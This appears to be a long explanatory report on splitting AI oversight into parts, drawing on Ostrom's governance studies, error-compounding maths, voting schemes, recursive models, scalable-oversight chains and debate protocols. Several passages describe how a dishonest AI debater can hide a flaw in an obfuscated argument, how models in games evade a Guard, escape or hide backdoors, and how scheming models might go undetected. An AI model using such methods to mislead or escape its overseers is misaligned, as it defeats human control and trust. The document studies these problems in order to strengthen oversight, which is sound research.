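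These results apply when overseers propose repairs as well as judging the work. They do not apply directly to overseers who only judge a finished piece of work, because those overseers are not searching for a better one. The results also apply when a developer tunes a panel by adjusting each judge's instructions separately and keeping the changes that make the panel more accurate. For example, the panel might be more accurate if one judge flagged more problems and another flagged fewer, even though either change alone would make it less accurate. A developer who adjusted one judge at a time would then never find the better pair of instructions.

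Marengo and Dosi show that finding the right blocks is harder than solving the problem itself. In random problems, even a little dependence spread across all the components usually left no way to divide the problem perfectly into smaller blocks. People therefore divide real work by judgement and revise the division as they go. Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying how they do this.

### Police services in 80 metropolitan areas

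Ostrom was a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how people govern shared resources. The arrangements she studied were modular, though that was not her term for them. She wrote about polycentric governance, in which many formally independent centres of decision-making take one another into account, and about nested enterprises, in which small organisations operate inside larger ones that handle different problems.

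The first of these ideas came from Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), who challenged the view that a city region with many separate governments is essentially pathological in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*. Simon was also an important influence on Elinor Ostrom. She listed his *The Sciences of the Artificial* among the ten books that had influenced her most, and described her own framework as one for analysing nearly decomposable systems (Cervesato 2025, *Elinor Ostrom, reader of Herbert A. Simon*). Most of this evidence comes from her later writing, and Cervesato presents the connection as a retrospective reconstruction, so the evidence that she came to understand her work in Simon's terms is stronger than the evidence that she began with them.

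Policing was a good test because reformers were sure that American cities had divided it too finely. National commissions and other bodies had proposed cutting the number of police agencies in metropolitan areas by as much as 90% and abolishing departments with fewer than 10 to 50 officers, depending on the proposal. In *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery*, Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker (1976) pointed out that none of the major recommendations cited empirical evidence.

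Ostrom and her co-authors studied a stratified sample of 80 metropolitan areas in 31 states, drawn from the 200 that had fewer than 1.5 million people and did not cross a state line. More than 1,400 agencies provided patrol, traffic control or criminal investigation in those 80 areas. The median agency with a patrol service had 12 full-time employees, although most officers worked for much larger departments.

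Small departments put a much larger share of their officers on patrol. Municipal departments with ten or fewer officers assigned nearly all of them to patrol on average, while those with more than 150 assigned 56%. At 10 p.m., the median department with 5 to 20 officers had a fifth to a quarter of them on the street, compared with about an eighth in the median department with more than 150. Specialised duties explain only part of the difference, because large departments also had a smaller share of their *patrol* officers on the street.

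The number of officers on the street is an input, and a high number does not show that residents are safer. Large departments may also have fewer officers free for patrol partly because they do specialised work that smaller neighbours rely on. Studies that compared similar neighbourhoods provide better evidence on performance. For example, Ostrom and Whitaker's *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* compared a big-city department with two neighbourhood-sized ones that served Black residents. Ostrom's group made similar comparisons in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated them in Grand Rapids and Nashville. No large centralised department did better than smaller ones across the various measures of service. However, these studies were not experiments, and similar neighbourhoods can still differ in ways that affect policing.

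The pattern was different for services that support police work without reaching citizens directly. Only 8% of the agencies in the 80 areas did their own laboratory analysis, and only 15% trained their own recruits. Eighty-three agencies, nearly half of them run by states, did the laboratory work for all 80 areas, and 31 regional academies trained recruits. Ostrom and colleagues explain this by economies of scale. A laboratory needs expensive equipment, and a department with ten officers would rarely use it.

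Radio dispatch fits this pattern less neatly, because most departments ran their own. Ostrom and Parks nevertheless found in a later analysis that police got more done with given resources in areas where few agencies handled radio communications and laboratory work, and also in areas where many agencies served citizens directly. Departments had apparently found the better scale for laboratories on their own, but not always for dispatch.

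A police department therefore had no single best size, because its services had different best sizes. In *Organizational economics* (2010), Ostrom objected that many policy prescriptions lump all types of police service together. The reformers had concluded that a ten-person department should not exist because it could not run a laboratory, but the department only needed access to a laboratory run by someone else.

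### Duplication and unclear responsibility

Ostrom and colleagues found very little of the duplicated work that critics of polycentric systems expect from agencies with overlapping territories. Agencies usually took turns. In some small towns, for example, the municipal police patrolled from eight in the morning until midnight and the county sheriff for the rest of the night. State police often patrolled the freeways while local police kept to other roads. Agencies investigating crimes more often planned the work together. About nine in ten agencies also gave or received emergency help across their boundaries, and half of those that did both had no formal agreement to do so.

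This answers the charge of waste fairly well, but the charge of unclear responsibility is harder to answer. In *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform*, Ostrom quotes the Committee for Economic Development, which complained in 1972 that the complexity of American federalism made "evasion of responsibility easy". Taking turns clarifies who should be on duty at a given hour. But when a crime goes unsolved after a town's police, the sheriff and a state laboratory each did part of the work, counting who provides which service does not show who should answer for the failure. Defenders of polycentric systems reply that a town can change its contract with a larger supplier and that dissatisfied residents can move away, whereas a neighbourhood inside a large city has little say over either. These options put pressure on the system to perform only if residents can tell which part of it failed.

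Governments later tried to reproduce the benefits of small departments through community policing. A more recent working paper, *The Relevance of the Municipality Debate for the Solution of Collective Action*, reports that these efforts spread widely but were generally ineffective and often unsustainable. The paper accepts that small departments with strong community involvement did well in Ostrom's studies. It attributes the later failures to incompatibilities among the nested organisations that provide public safety and to perverse incentives from federal policy. If this is right, a bad arrangement at the higher levels of a polycentric system can undo the benefits of arranging the smallest units well. The same could happen to a panel of careful judges if the level above rewarded them for finishing quickly.

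### Groundwater basins in California

The best example of levels with different functions comes from Ostrom's research on groundwater near Los Angeles, which she began for her 1965 doctoral thesis and reinterpreted in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Landowners and many private and public water companies pumped water from the Raymond, West and Central basins. Until the mid-twentieth century, California had not clearly defined how much each of them had a right to pump. Water that one user pumped was unavailable to the rest, and overpumping the basins near the coast let in seawater, which could ruin them for everyone.

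In Simon's terms, a basin is a piece with strong links inside it. Users cannot protect it by each looking after their own wells, since a user who cuts back alone loses water and barely slows the damage. But they do not need a single owner who decides everything either. As Cervesato recounts, they built up a set of institutions in stages:

1. The users formed water associations, which gave them somewhere to meet and a way to find out about the physical structure of the basins and one another's intentions.
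2. They negotiated limits on pumping. Discussion by itself had not changed how much anybody pumped, but it made an enforceable agreement possible.
3. A court ratified the agreement and defined each user's rights, which users could then trade.
4. A watermaster service in the state's Department of Water Resources oversaw the arrangement.
5. Special water districts took on problems that individual users could not handle, such as replenishing the basins.

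Ostrom stressed that nobody had this structure in mind at the start. The full set of institutions was a major investment that no user would have made while the others might still refuse to cooperate. But an association took little to set up and was useful even if nothing followed from it. Each change then made the next one less risky. This resembles the search in Marengo and Dosi's model, except that a group in the model cannot make two changes together if they belong to different units, whereas the associations let users agree to all cut back at once.

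Ostrom used this and many other cases to derive eight design principles for institutions that keep a shared resource in good condition over generations. Three are particularly relevant here. The monitoring principle requires that someone who is a user, or who answers to the users, checks the condition of the resource and the users' behaviour. The conflict resolution principle requires that users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes, including disputes about what a rule means. The eighth principle, nested enterprises, applies to larger systems and divides activities such as monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement among several layers, so that each problem goes to a layer large enough to deal with it. Cervesato regards this as a clear recognition of near-decomposability.

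In the basins, users still decided when and how to pump within their rights. The higher levels did work that no user could have done alone, such as gathering facts about the whole basin, making agreements binding and checking compliance. Very little of this work involved combining decisions made at lower levels.

Ostrom did not offer the principles as a blueprint, and she later thought "best practices" would have been a better name for them. She doubted that anyone could identify an optimal arrangement when the rules and the environment keep changing. The principles come from studying which institutions survived, so they are weaker evidence about what imposing the same features on a new group would do.

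### Different grains for different parts of oversight

These cases suggest that a developer shouldn't divide every part of a review equally finely. In the replication example with 116 criteria, checks on individual settings could go to many judges with one criterion each, because each check requires little knowledge of the others. One agent could run the program once and send the results to every judge, just as one laboratory serves many police departments. Searching for ways the program might cheat would require a judge who sees the whole submission, because cheating could involve any part of it.

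The levels above the judges would also need to do more than collect verdicts. One could judge a random sample of criteria again to check whether the first judges were careful. Another could settle cases where two judges make opposite assumptions about whether the program uses a certain dataset. Somebody also has to receive reports of problems that the rubric doesn't cover and have the authority to add a criterion.

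However, much of what made Ostrom's small units effective is missing from a panel of models. The pumpers stood to lose their water if the basins failed, so they had a reason to learn about the basins, attend meetings and watch one another. A copy of a model loses nothing if a bad submission passes. The developer can train it to judge carefully, but then has to verify that the training worked, which is part of the problem oversight is supposed to solve. Pumpers also monitor one another well because one who breaks an agreement usually wants something different from the others, whereas copies of one model are more likely to miss the same things.

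Ostrom also insisted that the people who live under a set of rules should design them. Cervesato points out that she differed here from Simon, who was more willing to imagine planners designing an organisation from above. Panels of overseers fit Simon's view better, because a developer chooses the judges and divides the questions among them. The judges could suggest changes to the rubric, but letting them rewrite it without human approval would be risky if the purpose is to keep AI systems under human control.

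Local knowledge is the hardest thing to reproduce among AI judges. A town's police officers know its streets because they work there, and a distant headquarters could not easily learn what they know, which is part of the case for small police departments. A judge that reads only the training code knows more about it than the other judges do only because the developer did not show it to them. The developer could give any judge the whole submission, and the only extra work would be reading it. The economies of scale that Ostrom found carry over more easily, since sharing a laboratory or the results of a program run saves money whether or not the people or models that use them have a stake in the outcome.

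## How errors grow in deep decomposition trees

Even when a task splits cleanly into modules, every extra piece is another chance to make a mistake. Whether these mistakes ruin the final judgement depends mostly on how the answers are combined and whether anyone corrects the mistakes before they reach the top of the tree.

### When every leaf must be right

Suppose that every question above the leaves splits into b sub-questions, and that the tree has depth d. It then has b<sup>d</sup> leaves. If each leaf is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is

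P = (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>, where N = b<sup>d</sup>

Splitting a task ten ways at each of three levels produces 1,000 leaves. If each leaf is right 99% of the time, all 1,000 are right only about 0.004% of the time, since 0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.00004. For a 90% chance that all are right, each leaf could be wrong only about once in 9,500 answers.

Having three copies answer each leaf and taking the majority answer greatly reduces errors. A leaf then goes wrong only when at least two copies do, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or about 0.03%. All 1,000 leaves are right about 74% of the time, but this takes three times as much compute.

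| Depth | Leaves | One answer per leaf | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 100 | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 99% |
| 4 | 10,000 | practically 0 | 5% | 91% |

Going from three votes to five more than makes up for a tenfold increase in leaves. But if all three copies tend to make the same mistake, voting triples the work and corrects very little.

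*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the conditions under which the same formula holds for a chain of agents. Their errors must be independent, every agent must be equally likely to err, and no later agent may correct an earlier agent's mistake. If later agents sometimes correct mistakes, the formula still gives an upper limit on how often the chain fails.

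### Averages, false alarms and second looks

The formula does not apply when the final answer is an average. If a score averages 1,000 equally weighted yes-or-no verdicts and 1% of them are wrong, the score is off by at most one percentage point, and by less if some of the errors cancel.

The 0.004% figure can also mislead when overseers are looking for flaws. Suppose a developer rejects a program if any of 1,000 overseers reports a flaw in its part, and each overseer is wrong 1% of the time. A sound program will almost certainly be rejected, with ten false alarms on average. But if one part has a flaw, its overseer misses it only 1% of the time. The 0.004% figure is therefore the chance that a sound program passes, and doesn't measure how many flaws get through. False alarms also take fairly little work to resolve, because somebody can recheck ten parts instead of a thousand. Rechecking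 those parts doesn't help with a missed flaw, because it raises no alarm.

A higher-level overseer's ability to catch errors depends on what it sees. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge in a stack sees only what the judge below passes up, later judges never have information that earlier ones lacked. An overseer that receives only the verdict "criterion 40: pass" cannot tell whether the judge read the code carefully. The overseer may still notice contradictions between verdicts, but catching other mistakes requires extra reading of the submission itself.

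Regular correction can still stop errors from building up. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) adapts John von Neumann's work on making reliable machines from unreliable components, and places a corrective stage after every few steps of a chain. The error stays bounded however long the chain becomes, as long as each corrective stage makes fewer mistakes than have accumulated since the previous correction. It also recommends checking the early stages most heavily, because everything later depends on them.

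### Mistakes in splitting and merging

In a tree, everything depends on the first split. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a failure on the question of who the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton, was. When a large model split the question, the sub-questions were who the earl's father was and who the father's mother was, and a small model found both. When the small model also did the splitting, the first sub-question was who the earl's *mother* was. The searches worked properly, but the answer was wrong. Voting on the leaves could not have helped, since every copy would have been answering the wrong question.

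A tree with ten-way splitting over three levels has 111 questions above its leaves. Each of them has to be split, and the answers to its parts merged. If every split is perfect and each merge is right 99% of the time, all 111 merges succeed only 33% of the time. With a majority vote of three at each leaf, the whole tree would then be right about 24% of the time, instead of the 74% it would reach with perfect merges.

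Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, include all three kinds of step in one formula:

accuracy = φ<sub>d</sub> × φ<sub>m</sub> × (the accuracies on all the sub-problems, multiplied together)

Here φ<sub>d</sub> is the chance of splitting the problem correctly and φ<sub>m</sub> the chance of merging the answers correctly. Splitting can beat a direct attempt only if φ<sub>d</sub>φ<sub>m</sub> is higher than the chance of solving the whole problem directly and every sub-problem is easier than the whole. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that splitting is better. Suppose a model solves a problem directly 60% of the time, and splitting and merging each succeed 90% of the time. With ten sub-problems, splitting gives the right answer 66% of the time if the model solves each sub-problem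 with 98% accuracy, but only 48% of the time if that accuracy is 95%, which is worse than a direct attempt.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested this with the model Llama 3 70B. One task was to join up a particular letter from each word in a list of 5 to 90 words. To use a comparable amount of computation, the methods that did not split the list could make several attempts and choose the most consistent answer. Splitting did not help with short lists, and the length at which it began to help differed between comparisons, even with the same model. It began to do better somewhere between 20 and 50 words when the prompts contained examples of the same task, and between 10 and 20 words in another comparison whose prompts contained only examples of other tasks. In a task where some steps needed the results of others, it began to do better between five and seven words.

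Their method can also recover from errors. The merging prompt includes the parent question and tells the model to fix any mistakes it finds in the partial answers. If a sub-question is missing its list, for instance, the model can ignore the useless answer and solve the parent question directly. But this works only when the parent question is easy enough to solve directly, which is unlikely near the top of a tree built for questions that no single overseer can answer.

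The steps themselves can also get less reliable as depth grows. The research group EleutherAI found this in much earlier trials, in which GPT-3, released in 2020, evaluated nested arithmetic expressions by writing out the intermediate steps.

| Levels of nesting | Right, with steps | Right, answering directly | Steps with a mistake | Malformed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 34% | 5% |
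| 2 | 39% | 4% | 59% | 26% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 80% | 46% |

If each level had been as reliable as the first, accuracy would have been 44% at two levels and 29% at three. The actual figures were lower, partly because longer expressions led to more unbalanced brackets. When each calculation branched into several others, accuracy fell even faster, from 22% at one level to 0.9% at three. These results are weak evidence about current models, but they are a reason not to assume that accuracy measured on easy leaves will hold in a deeper tree.

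### A million steps without a mistake

The most impressive success for voting comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, a model made one move and wrote out the new position for the next call.

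For every move, the system kept sampling answers until one had k more votes than any other. If the correct answer has probability p in each sample, and all the other samples go to one rival, then the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

Suppose p is 99.9%, which is roughly right for the model they used. With one sample per move, the full solution would almost certainly contain a mistake. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three gives about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of samples grows in proportion to s × ln s.

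Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small model, and required a lead of three votes. They also discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. The system completed every move without an error. One move took 18 rounds of voting, but mistakes were mostly close to independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times.

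However, the researchers knew a great deal beforehand. Every prompt contained a strategy that determines the correct move from any position, and they had already decided that each move would be one step. They also knew the right answers, so they could measure p on a sample and choose k before the full run. The result shows that a small model can carry out a correct decomposition very reliably, but not that a model can find one, as an overseer of an unfamiliar program would have to do. Meyerson and colleagues leave finding decompositions mostly to future work, though they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where models also chose the splits.

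Their cost law favours one step per call, but only on the assumption that a call for m steps costs m times as much as a call for one. Both calls have to read the same instructions. Under the law, if the votes must match on a whole block of m steps, the cost is multiplied by about 1/p<sup>m−1</sup>. With p at 99%, blocks of 100 steps cost 2.7 times as much as single steps, and blocks of 1,000 cost more than 20,000 times as much. If reading the instructions costs ten times as much as writing one step, however, the cheapest block is about 27 steps long, at roughly a sixth of the cost of single steps. This is the same kind of trade-off as in Becker and Murphy's model, with rereading as the coordination cost.

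The exponential penalty for large blocks applies to only some oversight tasks, because it arises when each step depends on the one before and voters have to agree on the whole sequence. A panel grading 116 separate criteria can vote on each criterion, even if every judge returns all 116 verdicts. Giving judges fewer criteria may still make them more accurate, but the million-step result is not evidence of this.

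*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) relates the result to a theory in which networks of agents can bring the error rate close to zero by splitting a task and cross-checking the parts. The theory covers agents that sometimes fail to settle a claim, but not debates, where an agent may be persuasive, confident and wrong. This is a serious gap for oversight, because the work under review may contain arguments written to persuade.

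### Where extra votes make things worse

The same voting rule failed on a puzzle with only fewer than 200 moves. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places along a row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the correct strategy, had them make one move per call, and required a lead of three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with n = 11, but never with n = 13, which takes 195 moves.

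The reason is that o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few particular moves. If p is 40%, the voting formula gives the correct answer a 23% chance of winning with a required lead of three votes and only a 2% chance with a lead of ten, so more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. Length was not the main problem, since GPT-5.2 failed every run with n = 15 but succeeded in 96% of runs with n = 16, which takes 33 more moves.

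Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to use larger steps only where the samples differ. If all the samples for a move are the same, the system accepts it. Otherwise the model works through eight moves at a time, from both the current position and the previous one, and the system uses these longer attempts to vote on the disputed move. Working further ahead often reveals that a move leads to trouble. The method raised success to 76% for o4-mini with n = 13 and to 100% for GPT-5.2 with n = 15. It would not catch a wrong move that appeared in every sample, because the system would accept that move without running the longer attempts.

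### Recursion depth in language models

Yang, Srebro and Li give a theoretical argument for deep trees in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026). They consider a model that can hold only a limited amount of text at once but can call itself on sub-problems. With deep recursion, the model can solve problems that no method confined to a single text can solve, however well that method summarises its notes. Shallow recursion does not have this advantage. But the depth used in the proof may grow exponentially with the size of the model's working notes, and the proof assumes that the model makes no mistakes. At such depths, even a tiny error rate per call would ruin the result without some form of correction.

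Measured results are much more mixed. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that keeps a long text outside the model. The model writes code to inspect the text and pass pieces of it to further model calls. These are ordinary calls at depth 1, but at greater depths the called models can also write code and make further calls. The table gives scores out of 100.

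| Task | Model | No sub-calls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining pairs of entries | GPT-5 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Labelling and counting entries | GPT-5 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Questions about a codebase | GPT-5 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
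| Questions across 1,000 documents | GPT-5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls, gained steadily from depth on the pairs task, where the work grows with the square of the input length. It gained little beyond depth 1 on most of the other tasks. Qwen3-Coder scored lower at depths 2 and 3 than at depth 1 on three of the four tasks, and improved only on the questions across 1,000 documents. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weaker results to its frequent syntax errors, which deeper recursion spreads to the sub-calls. The pairs task has only 20 questions, so small differences there could easily be chance, but GPT-5's rise from 58 to 76 is hard to attribute to chance.

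Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the experiment with two other models. On the labelling task, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% without recursion, 42% at depth 1 and 34% at depth 2. Kimi K2 fell from 87% to 60% and then 55%. DeepSeek's 0% is misleading because it had found answers but not given them in the required format. Wang also ran each condition only once, on 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop between depths 1 and 2 amounts to fewer than two questions. The slowdown is clearer. On a simple search that DeepSeek completed perfectly in 3.6 seconds without recursion, depth 2 took 344.5 seconds and reduced accuracy to 70%.

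### Chains of weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Depth has a different meaning in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues. They study a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. This divides the gap in ability between the first overseer and the final system instead of dividing a question, and oversight must succeed at every step.

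Engels and colleagues model each link as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a system trying to evade oversight, the Houdini. They rate the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven. Suppose that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. If the total gap in ability is G points, the Guard has an advantage of A points against a Houdini of equal ability, and the chain has n equal links, the chance that every link holds is

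(1 + 10<sup>(G/n − A)/400</sup>)<sup>−n</sup>

More links make each gap smaller, but they also add places where the chain can break. The researchers therefore calculated the result for every n from 1 to 20 and took the highest. With a gap of 1,000 points and a Guard advantage of 800, for example, six links are best:

| Links | Chance that one link holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
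| 2 | 85% | 72% |
| 6 | 97% | 86% |
| 20 | 99% | 77% |

If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, a single link is always best. With a gap of 400 points, a single link holds 9% of the time and two links hold 6% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then measured Guard and Houdini skill in four games, using up to 14 models. For a gap of 400 points, their estimates of success with the best number of links were:

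| Game | What the Guard does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Works out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decides whether a program hides a malicious change | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI system escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is not very reassuring, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number of links rose with the gap, because Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did. In Backdoor Code, where Houdinis gained more, two links were best for an intermediate range of gaps and one link was best for larger gaps.

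These figures are estimates, because nobody has built such chains. The experiments tested one link at a time, and the calculation assumes that links fail independently. The models' general ratings also spanned only 274 points, so even the 400-point figures extrapolate the fitted lines beyond the data. Engels and colleagues expect success to fall further as the gap widens.

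## Flaws that appear only when the parts are recombined

The combined judgement can be wrong even if every overseer judges its own piece well. An argument may have so many steps that overseers can check only a few, while nobody knows which step is bad. Or each piece of evidence may be sound on its own, but all of it depends on the same doubtful assumption.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

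In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. In the recursive form, a debater splits a claim into subclaims, the debate continues on only one of them, and this repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to assess. One short path through a huge tree of subclaims can settle the question, as long as a debater who knows the conclusion is false can steer the debate towards the mistake.

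In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong overall, but in which neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can argue that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but a reliable way to tell which one would be enough to factor the number, which neither debater can do.

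Further splitting does not help. The dishonest debater can keep halving the ranges until, after about 2,000 halvings, the claim concerns a single number, which even a weak judge can check with one division. But the debate checks only one of these numbers, and the honest debater has practically no chance of choosing one that is a factor.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. If the answer is wrong, either the subclaim or the implication must be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which. Splitting each claim in the same way gives four claims, then eight, and 1,024 after ten levels. In the simplest case, exactly one claim is false at each level, so a judge who checks ten of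 the 1,024 at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

A correct argument looks almost identical to a flawed one of the same length. In both cases, one debater says every step holds, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere but cannot point to it. A judge who rejects every such argument also rejects the correct ones. Splitting the argument also shrinks the disagreement at each leaf. With one flaw somewhere in 1,024 steps, the honest debater can say only that each step is about 99.9% likely to be right, while the opponent says 100%. In partly expanded trees for one honest physics argument, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

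They do not think the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof that the test works. In the physics debates, they found no comparable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart. However, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how often obfuscation would succeed.

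They conclude that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. A panel that checks every leaf, as in the replication example with 116 criteria, doesn't depend on a random search, though errors can still build up across its leaves. A random search can miss important flaws in trees too large to check in full, which are the trees where debate and iterated amplification were expected to bring the largest savings.

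### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. One AI system, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question and splits it into subclaims. The other, Bob, only estimates how likely the claims are to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward in proportion to the probability that Bob gave to Alice's answer.
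2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, Alice on average gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses and Bob gains.
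5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it. At the bottom of the tree, human judgement settles the claim and replaces the new probability in step 4.

Suppose that Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. If so, the conclusion is false, even though each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. Alice will probably choose a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice splits that subclaim in the same way, Bob will be off by one point at the next level. Alice gains very little because it can't find the flaw either.

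The main theorem has two parts. In the formulas, d is the depth of the tree and s measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim, and the argument is no more sensitive than s, then whatever Bob does

Alice's expected payoff ≥ 1 / s<sup>d+1</sup>

And for every strategy that Alice might use, honest or not, Bob has a strategy such that

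Alice's expected payoff ≤ (chance that Alice's answer is correct) / s<sup>d+1</sup> + η

where η can be as small as we like if Bob uses enough computation. An Alice that is right 90% of the time therefore earns at most 90% of the honest payoff, plus η. Training that raises Alice's payoff should push Alice towards correct answers.

The requirement on s, called stability, is that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most s × ε, however the errors are correlated. Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and eight of twelve do. Overturning two of the eight at random always destroys the majority, but each is overturned with a probability of only 1/4, so s is 4. If an argument instead has twelve steps that must all be right, changing one at random always breaks it, but each step is changed with a probability of only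 1/12, so s is 12.

The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows as s<sup>d</sup>. With three levels of twelve-way splits, that is about 64 debates for arguments like the drug example and 1,728 for arguments in which every step is essential. The tree has 1,728 leaves, so in the second case the protocol does no better than checking leaves at random.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol needs stability only so that honest arguments can win. Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable. But the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. The difficulty Barnes and Christiano described therefore remains for unstable arguments, of which mathematical proofs are the obvious example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making proofs machine-checkable and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain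 evidence.

The theorem also does not yet provide a usable method. It proves that a good strategy for Bob exists, but constructing it requires knowing the right answers, so training would have to find it some other way. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims. For twelve subclaims, this factor is about 69 billion, and stable arguments tend to need many subclaims that support one another. Bob's strategy also repeatedly consults Alice's, so Bob has to be roughly as capable as Alice, and a weak overseer can do only the final check. The paper's current version, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

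### Ten papers and one shared assumption

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a case where AI agents take over research on whether the next, more capable model is safe. Somebody must combine the results into an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the research agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

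Splitting the assessment leaves some questions that still call for judgement, such as how much an experiment on a model organism (a model that researchers deliberately gave some flaw) reveals about the new model. Experts may disagree about this, and a misjudgement could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is useful if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question whether this is so.

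They also argue that existing protocols have no good way to combine probabilities whose errors are correlated. In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each of which gives some evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. The example has no figures, so suppose that each paper doubles the odds that the model is safe, starting from even odds. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, leaving a 0.1% chance of scheming. Ten papers that all repeat the same evidence would only double the odds, leaving a 33% chance.

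Real cases will usually fall in between, but a small doubt about a shared assumption greatly weakens the combined evidence. Suppose each paper always reports a good result if the model is safe. If the model is scheming, each paper has a 50% chance of reporting a good result when the theory they share is correct, and always reports one when the theory is wrong. With a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, the probability of ten good results from a scheming model is 0.9/1,024 + 0.1, or about 10%. The ten papers together multiply the odds of safety by about 10, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory could not raise that factor above 10.

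These flaws can appear even when no individual paper contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that correlations can come from the agents' shared weights and training, from biases that human reviewers share, and from common research methods. Human research has the same problem, but they expect it to be worse with AI agents, which can produce much more research from the same few models.

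### How many overseers a panel is worth

We can put a number on the loss when several overseers judge the same thing. Suppose that n overseers each estimate a quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

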